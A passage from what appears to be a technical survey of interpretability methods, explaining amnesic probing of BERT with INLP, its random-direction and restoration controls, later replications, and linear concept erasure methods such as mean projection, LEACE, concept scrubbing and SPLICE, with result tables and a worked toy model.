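The algorithm has satisfied the definition, which can't be done here without changing w. The same is true of a strict reading of Harding's conditions. The experimenter can't simply stop after one round, because nothing in the vectors shows that the third entry is a separate property. The numbers would be identical if it were a third copy of z that the network got wrong on 20% of inputs, and then deleting it would be right.

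The experimenter could avoid this by training INLP on sentences in which the last noun disagreed with the subject half the time. Then w would no longer predict z, and the procedure would stop at (0, 0, w). This requires knowing about w beforehand and having labels for it. More data of the same kind would not help. *LEACE* (2023) and other later erasers are designed to make a smaller edit. Elazar and colleagues, who applied INLP to BERT's word predictions, expected it to remove correlated properties too and added controls to detect the damage.

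## Amnesic probing: removing a property and measuring behaviour

If a network uses a property for its task, deleting the property should make the network worse at the task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test BERT in *When Bert Forgets How To POS* ("POS" stands for part of speech). They published a revised version in 2021 as *Amnesic Probing*. They also reason that if deleting the property makes little or no difference, it isn't a significant part of how the network does the task.

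The second inference is sound as long as the deletion removes every form of the property that the network could read. But a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that the network uses the property, because almost any change to a vector can hurt performance, even one unrelated to the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore added two controls.

### The procedure

They used the 12-layer BERT. In the main experiments all twelve layers count as the encoder, and the part that follows is the word-prediction layer. The experiment therefore tests whether this final step uses the property:

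1. Run labelled text through BERT and record the last layer's vector h for 100,000 randomly chosen tokens.
2. Apply INLP to these vectors until linear classifiers fail.
3. Multiply the vector of each test token by the resulting matrix P and pass Ph to the word-prediction layer, without retraining it.
4. Compare the output with what BERT predicts from the original h.

The experiments covered six properties. The dependency label gives a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. Part of speech counts as two properties, one with 45 fine-grained tags and one with 12 coarse tags. Named-entity labels mark the names of people, places and organisations. The last two are whether a phrase begins at a word and whether one ends there.

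The simpler of their two measures is accuracy, the share of tokens for which BERT's top prediction is the right word. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares the whole list of probabilities before the edit, p, with the list after it, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over all words v in the vocabulary. Suppose only two words are possible and the edit changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The top word is still the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the divergence is 0.23 (with natural logarithms). It is zero only if the edit leaves every probability as it was.

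"Amnesic Probing" runs every experiment in two settings. In the *unmasked* setting, BERT sees the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict, and gets about 94% of words right. In the *masked* setting, a mask marker replaces that word, so BERT has to infer it from the context and gets about 57% right. Most probing studies use unmasked text, but BERT's training relies mainly on masked words.

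### Two controls

INLP can remove hundreds of directions, and a vector that has lost that many may be useless for any purpose. As a *random-direction control*, Elazar and colleagues project out the same number of random directions instead and measure word accuracy again. If accuracy is higher than after INLP, they conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for the task. If the two accuracies are similar, they conclude that the property isn't significant for the task.

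The *restoration control*, which the researchers call "selectivity" (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name), checks whether INLP removed only the property. INLP also deletes anything else that helps a linear classifier guess the label, such as a word's position in the sentence, which correlates with its syntactic function. To restore the correct label, the researchers give each value of the property its own list of 32 numbers and attach the matching list to the erased vector. They then fine-tune the word-prediction layer on these longer vectors while keeping the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the loss of the label is enough to explain the drop; otherwise, INLP must have removed something else that mattered.

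Elazar and colleagues considered and rejected a third control, which was to run INLP on Hewitt and Liang's random tags. A classifier can only learn those tags by recognising words, so removing what it uses would erase word identity, which the output layer needs. When they tried it anyway, accuracy fell faster than with random directions but more slowly than with the real properties.

### Results when BERT can see the word

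The table gives the results for the unmasked setting. All values are percentages except the number of directions. The baseline is the share of the most common label.

| Property | Baseline | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Property erased | Random directions removed | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
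| Fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't need at this point. A linear probe finds them with 83 to 85% accuracy, about 25 points above the baseline, yet erasing them raises word accuracy by 0.21 and 0.32 points. Elazar and colleagues read this as a sign that the boundaries slightly harm the prediction, though differences this small may be noise. The KL divergence is 0.01, as low as for the random directions, so the other probabilities hardly changed either. The researchers suggest that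 BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them.

For the other four properties, removing the property lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does, and Elazar and colleagues conclude that syntax, part of speech and named entities are important for predicting words. The evidence is stronger for some properties than for others. For coarse part of speech, removing random directions lowers accuracy by 4.5 points and removing the property lowers it by 32.2, with KL divergences of 0.36 and 3.21. For dependency labels, removing 738 random directions leaves only 30 of the 768 dimensions and lowers accuracy to 12.31%. Removing the property's own directions instead lowers it by only 5 points more, so almost all of the 87-point loss would have occurred whatever the directions encoded.

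They also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is 0.085 with p = 0.871 (the coefficient appears in print as 8.5). There are three reasons to be careful with this result:

- With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could have detected only a near-perfect relationship.
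- The probe accuracies have very different baselines. Named entities have the highest accuracy, 93.53%, but guessing already gives 86.09%. If one subtracts the baselines first and then compares the probes' margins with the loss of word accuracy, the same table gives a correlation of 0.77.
- The loss follows the number of removed directions exactly. Dependency labels have the most directions and the largest loss, phrase ends have the fewest and the smallest, and the other four line up in between.

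Elazar and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. INLP removes a different share of the vector for each property, so they decline to rank the properties by importance. They also claim that good probe accuracy doesn't entail use. One counterexample is enough to show this, and phrase boundaries are one for the last step of the network. Showing that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general would require testing far more properties, with edits of equal size.

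### Results when the word is hidden

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | Property erased | Random directions removed | Label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 71.19 | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 78.32 | 675 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 84.40 | 240 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 | 66.49 |
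| Named entity | 90.68 | 95 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 | 60.35 |
| Phrase start | 85.53 | 35 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 83.21 | 52 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 | 60.80 |

Elazar and colleagues describe the trends as similar to those in the unmasked setting, which is true for coarse part of speech and named entities. But removing phrase boundaries now lowers accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so by their own rule BERT makes slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess the word.

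The row for dependency labels doesn't show whether BERT uses them. INLP removed 820 directions from vectors that have only 768 dimensions, which is possible because 820 counts the classifiers' weight rows (20 rounds with 41 labels each), and these can overlap. Together they evidently covered the whole space, since the researchers remark that all information was removed. The word-prediction layer then receives the same zero vector for every token and always gives the same answer, which is right 4.67% of the time. Removing random directions gives the same accuracy and the same KL divergence, 7.77. Under the stated rule, there is therefore no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels here, but the result isn't evidence against it either, because an output layer's response to constant input doesn't show what it would normally use. The 20.46% accuracy after restoration is about what one would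 get from guessing each word from its dependency label alone.

A later replication supports the idea that 4.67% is a floor. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the experiment for the first three properties, with INLP and two gentler erasers. In the INLP runs, accuracy was 4.67% both after removing 779 random directions in an unmasked run and after removing 900 in a masked run.

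Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' results for coarse part of speech in the masked setting are almost the same as the original results, with an accuracy of 33.29% after erasure and 54.29% after random removal. The results for the other two properties did not replicate. In the unmasked setting, accuracy was 8.74% after erasing dependency labels and 4.67% after removing random directions. For fine part of speech, it was 14.6% and 4.86%, whereas Elazar and colleagues had found 12.31% and 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to chance factors in INLP, such as the classifiers' starting weights, which affect how many rounds it takes. They had to remove 765 directions for fine part of speech instead of 585, and removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing of the representation.

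Their measurements also suggest that the random control can remove too much. In their masked run for dependency labels, INLP removed 738 directions, but the *rank* of the data (the number of independent dimensions it spans) fell by only 425, because some of the directions overlapped. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so removing 738 of them removes 738 dimensions. Consistent with this, the average cosine similarity between the old and new vectors, which is 1 if their directions are the same, was 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after random removal. Since the control removed some 300 more dimensions than INLP, its lower accuracy (9.24% against 16.96%) is unsurprising. Barez and colleagues still recommend comparing any ablation with random ones of the same size, which here would mean removing the same number of independent dimensions.

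### What restoration can hide

The restoration control supplies the label and also trains the output layer further, so its results are less reassuring than they look in most rows. When Elazar and colleagues attached the labels to intact vectors and fine-tuned, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original. Full recovery in the unmasked setting should therefore mean about 97 or 98%, rather than the original 94%. Coarse part of speech reaches that level, but fine part of speech falls about 5 points short and dependency labels about 24, so INLP removed more than the property in those two cases.

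In the masked setting, the label also hints at the hidden word. BERT has to infer that word's part of speech from the context, and a probe can read the fine tag from its vector only 78% of the time, whereas the control always supplies the correct tag. With coarse part of speech, accuracy after restoration is 9.5 points higher than before INLP removed anything, and a gain this large could conceal lasting damage to other information. Between the preprint and the journal version, accuracy after restoration rose from 52.69% to 59.51% for fine part of speech and from 59.79% to 66.49% for coarse, but the journal text still says that fine part of speech doesn't fully recover.

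In the toy model from the first section, both controls can approve a wrong conclusion. Reader 3 uses only w, which matches z on 80% of inputs, and INLP removes w along with z. These are the reader's accuracies in per cent:

| Condition | Reader 3 |
|---|---|
| Original state | 80 |
| z erased, two directions removed | 50 |
| Two random directions removed (average) | 62 |
| z handed back, output step retrained | 100 |

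Erasing z lowers reader 3's performance more than removing random directions does, and supplying the label then raises performance above its original level. An experimenter who followed the rules would wrongly report that reader 3 uses z. The random control does not reveal the error because removing random directions usually leaves part of w in place. The restoration control also fails to reveal it, because z is the answer to the task and a retrained reader can succeed with it whether or not the original reader used it.

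BERT predicts words rather than tags, but a word's tag narrows the choice, so a milder form of the same problem can occur.

### Which words suffer

Elazar and colleagues also broke down the damage by word class. They erased coarse part of speech in the masked setting and measured accuracy separately for words of each class. The table shows a selection, in per cent and ordered by loss:

| Class of the hidden word | Loss | Before | Part of speech erased | Random directions removed |
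|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 77.66 | 96.40 | 18.74 | 95.71 |
| Conjunction | 73.73 | 78.01 | 4.28 | 72.94 |
| Determiner | 65.66 | 82.29 | 16.64 | 83.53 |
| Pronoun | 37.06 | 70.29 | 33.23 | 61.93 |
| Adposition | 35.93 | 73.80 | 37.86 | 72.21 |
| Verb | 11.73 | 46.72 | 34.99 | 44.85 |
| Noun | 8.65 | 42.91 | 34.26 | 38.94 |
| Numeral | 6.91 | 40.32 | 33.41 | 40.19 |

After the erasure, BERT lost about 80% of its original accuracy on determiners and about 20% on nouns. In the sentences the researchers inspected, its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". They then ran an automatic tagger over BERT's predictions for 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks. The tagger labelled 200 of the predictions as nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards.

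This makes sense if BERT uses part of speech to choose words. English has only a handful of determiners, so knowing that one belongs in the gap leaves few candidates, while knowing that a noun belongs there leaves thousands. This is also the most specific evidence in the paper, since the errors are those one would expect from a model that has lost part of speech. Harding's criterion for use is that the output gets worse in an expected way, as it does here.

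The results for the smallest classes have another possible explanation. If a class has only a few words, the directions that identify the class may be much the same as those that identify the words. Erasing the tag would then also erase some of the information that identifies the words, and accuracy on them would fall even if the output layer did not use part of speech itself.

The researchers also erased only the distinction between one class and all others, using 60 rounds of INLP for each class, and measured accuracy over all words. Erasing "determiner or not" lowered accuracy by 5.94 points, "punctuation or not" by 3.86 and "noun or not" by 1.19, while removing random directions never lowered it by more than 0.92. So although nouns are a very common class, the difference between nouns and everything else doesn't account for the large effect of erasing all twelve tags.

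### Erasing a property in earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also applied INLP to the vectors of each layer before the last, replaced them with the projected ones and let the remaining layers run as usual. They left the vectors of BERT's special marker tokens unchanged because INLP hadn't been trained on them. Their first test was whether later layers recover the property, which they checked by training new probes on those layers.

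Later layers can often recover a property that was erased earlier. In the unmasked setting, erasing coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points after erasure in the upper half of the network. INLP removes only what linear probes can detect, and a layer isn't linear, so it can turn a trace that those probes miss into one that is easy to read. A layer may also reconstruct the part of speech from other information, since a vector that still identifies the word "cabinet" is good evidence that the word is a noun. In the masked setting, where the vector doesn't start from the word, part of speech was harder to recover after early erasure than after late erasure. After erasure from the second layer, later probes reached only 33 to 42%, little better than the 32% baseline.

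If later layers can rebuild a property, removing it from an earlier layer might not hurt performance even though the network depends on it. Unchanged performance is therefore weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

The researchers then measured how erasure at each layer affects the final word prediction, relative to random removal, and compared the results with the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues had reported. In the unmasked setting, layer 11 mattered most for named entities, where erasure cost 31.09 points. This agrees with the view that BERT handles them late. But layer 11 was also the most important for coarse part of speech, with a loss of 40.99 points, although the pipeline places part of speech in the early layers. In the masked setting, the picture was different again:

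| Property | Most important layers, masked setting |
|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | around 3, and 12 |
| Named entity | 4 |
| Phrase start | 5 and 7 |
| Phrase end | 6 |

These results suggest that probe accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to how much the model uses the property there. In the unmasked setting, probes predict coarse part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, so their accuracy doesn't show that layer 11 stands out. In the masked setting, they predict it accurately only towards the last layers, yet erasing it around layer 3 does some of the greatest damage to the model's predictions.

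The experiment establishes that word prediction depends on the linearly readable part of speech at layer 11, whichever layer produced it. Elazar and colleagues go further and write that their method reveals which layers are "actually responsible for processing properties", but the recovery results suggest a more modest reading. Erasure at layer 11 leaves only one layer to repair the damage, while erasure at layer 2 leaves ten, so the loss may be largest at layer 11 simply because repair is hardest there. INLP also removed different numbers of dimensions at different layers, which the researchers warn makes some comparisons unsafe. The models differed between studies too, since Elazar and colleagues used the 12-layer BERT and Tenney and colleagues mainly used the 24-layer one.

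### A smaller edit: grammatical number

Dependency labels cause this trouble because they have 41 values, so each round of INLP can remove up to 41 directions. Grammatical number has only two values, which allows a much smaller edit. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues applied amnesic probing to number in the 12-layer BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), using Linzen and colleagues' agreement sentences from Wikipedia. As in Goldberg's test, they hid the verb and checked whether BERT preferred the correct form.

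They chose a task that BERT can't do well without information about number. BERT does do it well, so it must use number somehow, but we still need to find out which part of the vectors it uses. They ran INLP separately on the vectors of nouns and of masked verbs, layer by layer. Then they erased number at either the subject or the masked verb. The table shows how many directions INLP removed and how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before BERT adds context.

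| Layer | Subject noun: directions | Subject noun: loss | Hidden verb: directions | Hidden verb: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

INLP removed at most 70 of the 768 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by 6 points at the subject and 3 at the verb in layer 0, and by at most 1 point in any later layer. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain losses of around 30 points. These losses are also about as large as they could reasonably be. If 68% of subjects are singular, as in Linzen and colleagues' collection, a model that usually gets 96 or 97% right would lose 28 or 29 points by always choosing the singular verb.

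Lasri and colleagues have a better control than random directions. They took the number directions learned from verbs and erased them at the subject, then did the same at the hidden verb with those learned from nouns. Neither edit had much effect, although both sets of directions encode number and erasing either set at the other position does great harm. BERT thus encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number almost perfectly from both, and from hidden verbs as well. Erasing the directions learned from this mixed set had little effect at the hidden verb, so the probe succeeded with directions the network doesn't rely on.

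A property can also be decodable from the same token at every layer but matter to the output only in some. Probes can read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. Erasing it from the subject ruins agreement up to layer 6 but makes no difference from layer 9 onwards, by which point the information must have reached other positions. At the hidden verb, number becomes readable over the first seven layers, but erasing it before layer 9 does almost no harm, presumably because later layers can still retrieve it from elsewhere in the sentence.

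To trace how information about the subject reaches the verb, Lasri and colleagues blocked *attention*, the operation by which a Transformer layer brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the hidden verb from attending to the subject over several layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped all tokens from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points, and blocking layers 2 to 8 had the largest effect. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

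Newer models also seem to contain both used and unused copies of grammatical number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied Pythia-70M, a small open model that predicts the next word. They trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a much larger set. Altering some of the features that mark plural nouns had no effect on the verb. When they removed the plural features that did affect the verb, the model gave plural subjects singular verbs, such as "is" after "the men in the park". The corresponding singular features had less influence. Tests on the larger models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

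Solinsky and Pakhomov take this asymmetry to mean that the model marks the plural and treats a noun without the mark as singular. If that is right, deleting the plural feature from "men" makes the later layers treat the noun as singular, rather than leaving the model uncertain about number. For plural nouns, then, removing the property amounts to changing its value.

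## Removing only the property: exact linear erasure

When INLP erased dependency labels from BERT's vectors for hidden words, it removed so many directions that nothing was left, partly because of how it chooses them. INLP often uses a support vector machine, which puts its boundary in the widest gap between two groups of points. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the points nearest the boundary then determine the direction, however many lie further inside each group. After the projection, most of the two groups may still lie apart, so INLP needs more rounds.

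Their alternative, *mean projection*, takes every point into account. It subtracts the average vector of one group from that of the other,

w = μ₊ − μ₋

and projects out this single direction. A property with n values needs n − 1 directions. On the gender labels for GloVe vectors, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 34.14%, about the same as the 34.9% that INLP reached, though INLP generally needed 10 to 15 rounds. INLP did better on three other measures: agreement with human judgements of word similarity (a correlation of 0.489 against 0.373) and two of three tests for gender bias in word associations. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by adding random projections after theirs. INLP's later rounds thus seem to act on the rest of the space much as random projections would.

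Two other groups also looked for smaller edits. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) fixes the number of directions to remove in advance and treats the choice of projection as a game against a linear classifier. Its method, R-LACE, looks for the projection that makes the classifier's lowest achievable loss as high as possible, whereas INLP removes what its current classifier uses. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2023) trains no classifier. Its method, *spectral removal*, computes the covariance of every entry of the vector with the label and projects out the directions in which it is strongest. For a property with two values, this is the same as mean projection.

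These methods worked well in practice, but it was not clear why one projection should be enough. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues explained why in *LEACE* and introduced a method of the same name (short for "least-squares concept erasure").

### Why equal means are enough

Let the property Z be 0 or 1, let π be the share of inputs where Z is 1, and let a linear probe compute the score u·h + b. The probe's loss has to be *convex* in the score, meaning that the loss at an average of scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores. Squared error and log loss are convex, but the number of wrong answers is not.

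1. Suppose both classes have the same mean vector, m. By convexity, the probe's average loss within each class is at least the loss it would have at the score u·m + b.
2. That score is the same for both classes, so a probe that ignored h and always gave it would do no worse. No linear probe can therefore beat the best constant guess.
3. Now suppose no linear probe beats the best constant guess under log loss, which is to give Z = 1 the probability π. If we change the weights u slightly from zero, the average loss changes at the rate E[(π − Z)h] = −Cov(h, Z). Unless this covariance is zero, a small step in the right direction would lower the loss.
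4. The covariance equals π(E[h | Z = 1] − E[h]), so it is zero exactly when the class means are equal.

Linear guarding, equal class means and zero covariance with the label are thus equivalent, as Belrose and colleagues prove for a property with any number of values. If an edit multiplies h by a matrix A and adds a constant, the new covariance is A·Cov(h, Z), and the edit guards the property if and only if that product is zero. The edit only has to delete the directions that covary with the label, and a property with k values has at most k − 1 of them.

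### The smallest edit that does this

Guarding determines what the edit deletes but not what it does with the rest. Earlier methods used orthogonal projection, because it moves a vector to the nearest point in the space at right angles to the deleted direction. An example from *LEACE* shows why this isn't always the smallest change. Let a and z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

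h = (a, a + z)

Only the second entry covaries with z. Orthogonal projection sets that entry to zero, which gives (a, 0) and a mean squared change of 2. But half of what the second entry contained can be recovered from the first. Replacing h with (a, a) keeps that half and still removes z, with a mean squared change of only 1.

LEACE finds the best replacement of this kind for any data:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

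Here m is the mean of all the vectors, and W is the *whitening matrix*, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. Multiplying by W gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between entries. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening, so here P isolates the part to delete. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

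Of all linear edits (with an added constant) that guard the property, this one minimizes the mean squared distance between old and new vectors. This holds for any distance defined by an inner product, however it weights the directions of the space. But the result concerns only average distance, and a small change to a vector can harm some other property more than a large one.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance by removing one direction. R-LACE also made only a small edit and brought accuracy close to chance, but it took around a hundred times as long.

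### LEACE on the toy model

The toy model's state is (z, z, w), where w equals z on 80% of inputs, and INLP reduced it to (0, 0, 0). The covariances of the three entries with z are 1, 1 and 0.6. LEACE replaces each entry with the closest linear combination of the entries that doesn't covary with z, and the only such combinations are multiples of

v = w − 0.6z

The first two entries don't covary with v, so they become 0, and the third becomes v. The table compares the erasers and lists the readers' accuracy as a percentage.

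| Edit | State | Mean squared change | Reader 1 (first entry) | Reader 2 (sum of first two) | Reader 3 (third entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z, z, w) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean projection | (−0.25v, −0.25v, 0.85v) | 2.46 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| LEACE | (0, 0, v) | 2.36 | 50 | 50 | 80 |

LEACE gives the right result for all three readers. Readers 1 and 2 lose their signal, while reader 3's answers do not change, because v always has the same sign as w. Mean projection also leaves reader 3's answers unchanged, but it adds a trace of w, with its sign reversed, to the first two entries. As an artefact of this edit, readers 1 and 2 answer the opposite of w and do worse than chance.

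Although the state is now linearly guarded, the sign of v still matches z on 80% of inputs. When z is +1, v is 0.4 four times out of five and −1.6 otherwise, which averages to zero. A probe that follows v is usually right by a small margin and occasionally wrong by a margin four times as large, and under a convex loss the two cancel out. Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so it is still 80%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In the toy model, AUROC is 0.64 after LEACE, where 0.5 is chance.

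The difference between loss and accuracy also explains why two findings about mean projection seem to conflict. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who count errors, warn that a few outliers can pull a mean so far that the projection guards badly. Belrose and colleagues prove that it always guards, but they measure loss. For data with outliers, Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing the mean with a multidimensional median, but this takes a great deal of computation for vectors with hundreds of entries.

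A nonlinear probe does better still: it can recover z every time, because the four possible inputs give v four different values (0.4, −1.6, 1.6 and −0.4). LEACE has put the information out of a linear probe's reach here without destroying any of it. Even a linear probe succeeds if we use only inputs where w is +1, since v is then 0.4 for one value of z and 1.6 for the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guarding a property over all inputs from guarding it within each class of the main task.

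### Scrubbing every layer

Elazar and colleagues erased a property from one layer at a time, and later layers could often rebuild it. INLP did too much damage for them to erase at every layer. LEACE makes smaller edits, so Belrose and colleagues can erase the property at every layer, which they call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the first layer's input, apply it, run the layer on the erased vectors, fit LEACE to its output, and so on to the last layer. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model would not work, because each edit changes the vectors later layers receive.

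They scrubbed part of speech from seven models that predict the next token. They fitted the erasers on about four million tokens and tested them on as many, using tags from an automatic tagger. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension at every layer. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

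| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
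| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute the higher losses under spectral removal to damage to other information, and note that they would have overestimated the effect if they had used only this method.

The same may be true of LEACE. In three of the four Pythia models, scrubbing raises the loss above that of a predictor that sees no context. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a working model that bad, so some of the loss probably arises because the network no longer functions normally. There was a sign of this in early runs. LEACE's projections can lengthen a vector, and at some layers of some models the vectors grew until the computation failed. The fix was to blend LEACE with spectral removal wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance. I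 trust the LLaMA results more, though there too the edit multiplies the loss by at least 2.5, while the random edit has no measurable effect.

They also repeated the single-layer experiment on BERT, with 18 coarse tags and the words visible. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left part of speech readable above the baseline, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11, which Elazar and colleagues had also singled out. INLP did the most harm at layer 6. The agreement on layer 11 is reassuring, although later layers may have undone the earlier erasures here too.

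### Amnesic probing again, with smaller edits

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, whose INLP runs only partly matched the original results, also tried mean projection and LEACE on BERT's last layer. They covered three of the six original properties, because the data for named entities and phrase boundaries was no longer available. Mean projection and LEACE each removed 41 directions for dependency labels, 45 for fine part of speech and 12 for coarse, and the control removed the same number of random ones. These are the word accuracies in per cent:

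| Property and setting | Before | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label, word visible | 94.12 | 8.74 | 79.49 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech, word visible | 94.12 | 14.60 | 65.39 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech, word visible | 94.12 | 72.95 | 86.87 | 90.18 | 93.95 |
| Dependency label, word hidden | 56.98 | 16.96 | 44.61 | 48.20 | 56.54 |
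| Fine part of speech, word hidden | 56.98 | 13.94 | 34.20 | 37.60 | 56.58 |
| Coarse part of speech, word hidden | 56.98 | 33.29 | 48.56 | 50.44 | 56.74 |

The results with LEACE still support the conclusion that BERT's output layer uses part of speech, and for fine tags the evidence is much stronger than with INLP. The evidence improves most for dependency labels. The original result for these labels with hidden words was uninterpretable, but LEACE lowers accuracy there by almost 9 points, compared with less than half a point for random removal.

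LEACE does not reproduce the original effect sizes. Elazar and colleagues found that erasing coarse part of speech with INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points when the word was visible, whereas erasing it with LEACE lowers accuracy by 4. Most of the loss under INLP evidently came from other information it removed. The restoration control supports this. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the dependency label, with the word visible, accuracy returned to 96.58% after LEACE but only to 87.06% after INLP.

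The two smaller edits, mean projection and LEACE, concentrated the damage in fewer word classes. Both still lowered accuracy on determiners by 67.65 points, while accuracy on nouns fell by 5.13 points with mean projection and rose slightly with LEACE. Accuracy on particles, the worst-hit class in the original study, did not fall. The percentages suggest that some of these classes contained only a few words, so the contrast between determiners and nouns is better evidence than any single figure.

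The random control also changes the vectors less than LEACE does, even though both remove the same number of dimensions. For visible words, the average cosine similarity to the original vectors was 0.97 after removing 41 random directions and 0.92 after LEACE erased dependency labels. Some of LEACE's extra damage could therefore come from the larger change to the vectors. The published numbers come from a single run, although the researchers report similar results in others.

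Phrase boundaries are the best example of a property that BERT encodes but doesn't need. Nobody has retested them here, but the complaint that INLP removes too much matters less for that result. If an edit removes more than the property and accuracy with the word visible still doesn't fall, that strengthens the case that the output layer didn't need the property.

### Keeping what the task needs

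Even an erasure that moves h as little as possible can remove information the model needs for its task, if that information correlates with the property. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore adds a second condition to LEACE. Its method, SPLICE, removes all covariance between h and the property while leaving the covariance between h and a chosen task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes h least.

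They also prove that the choice of projection makes no difference if one retrains an unregularised linear classifier on the erased vectors. Two projections that delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions, because the classifier can undo any difference in how they transform what remains. A frozen network can't adapt, so the choice matters for amnesic probing.

In one test they tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how much the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when a profession's stereotype score or factual score rises by one unit:

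| Model | Score | No edit | Spectral removal | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

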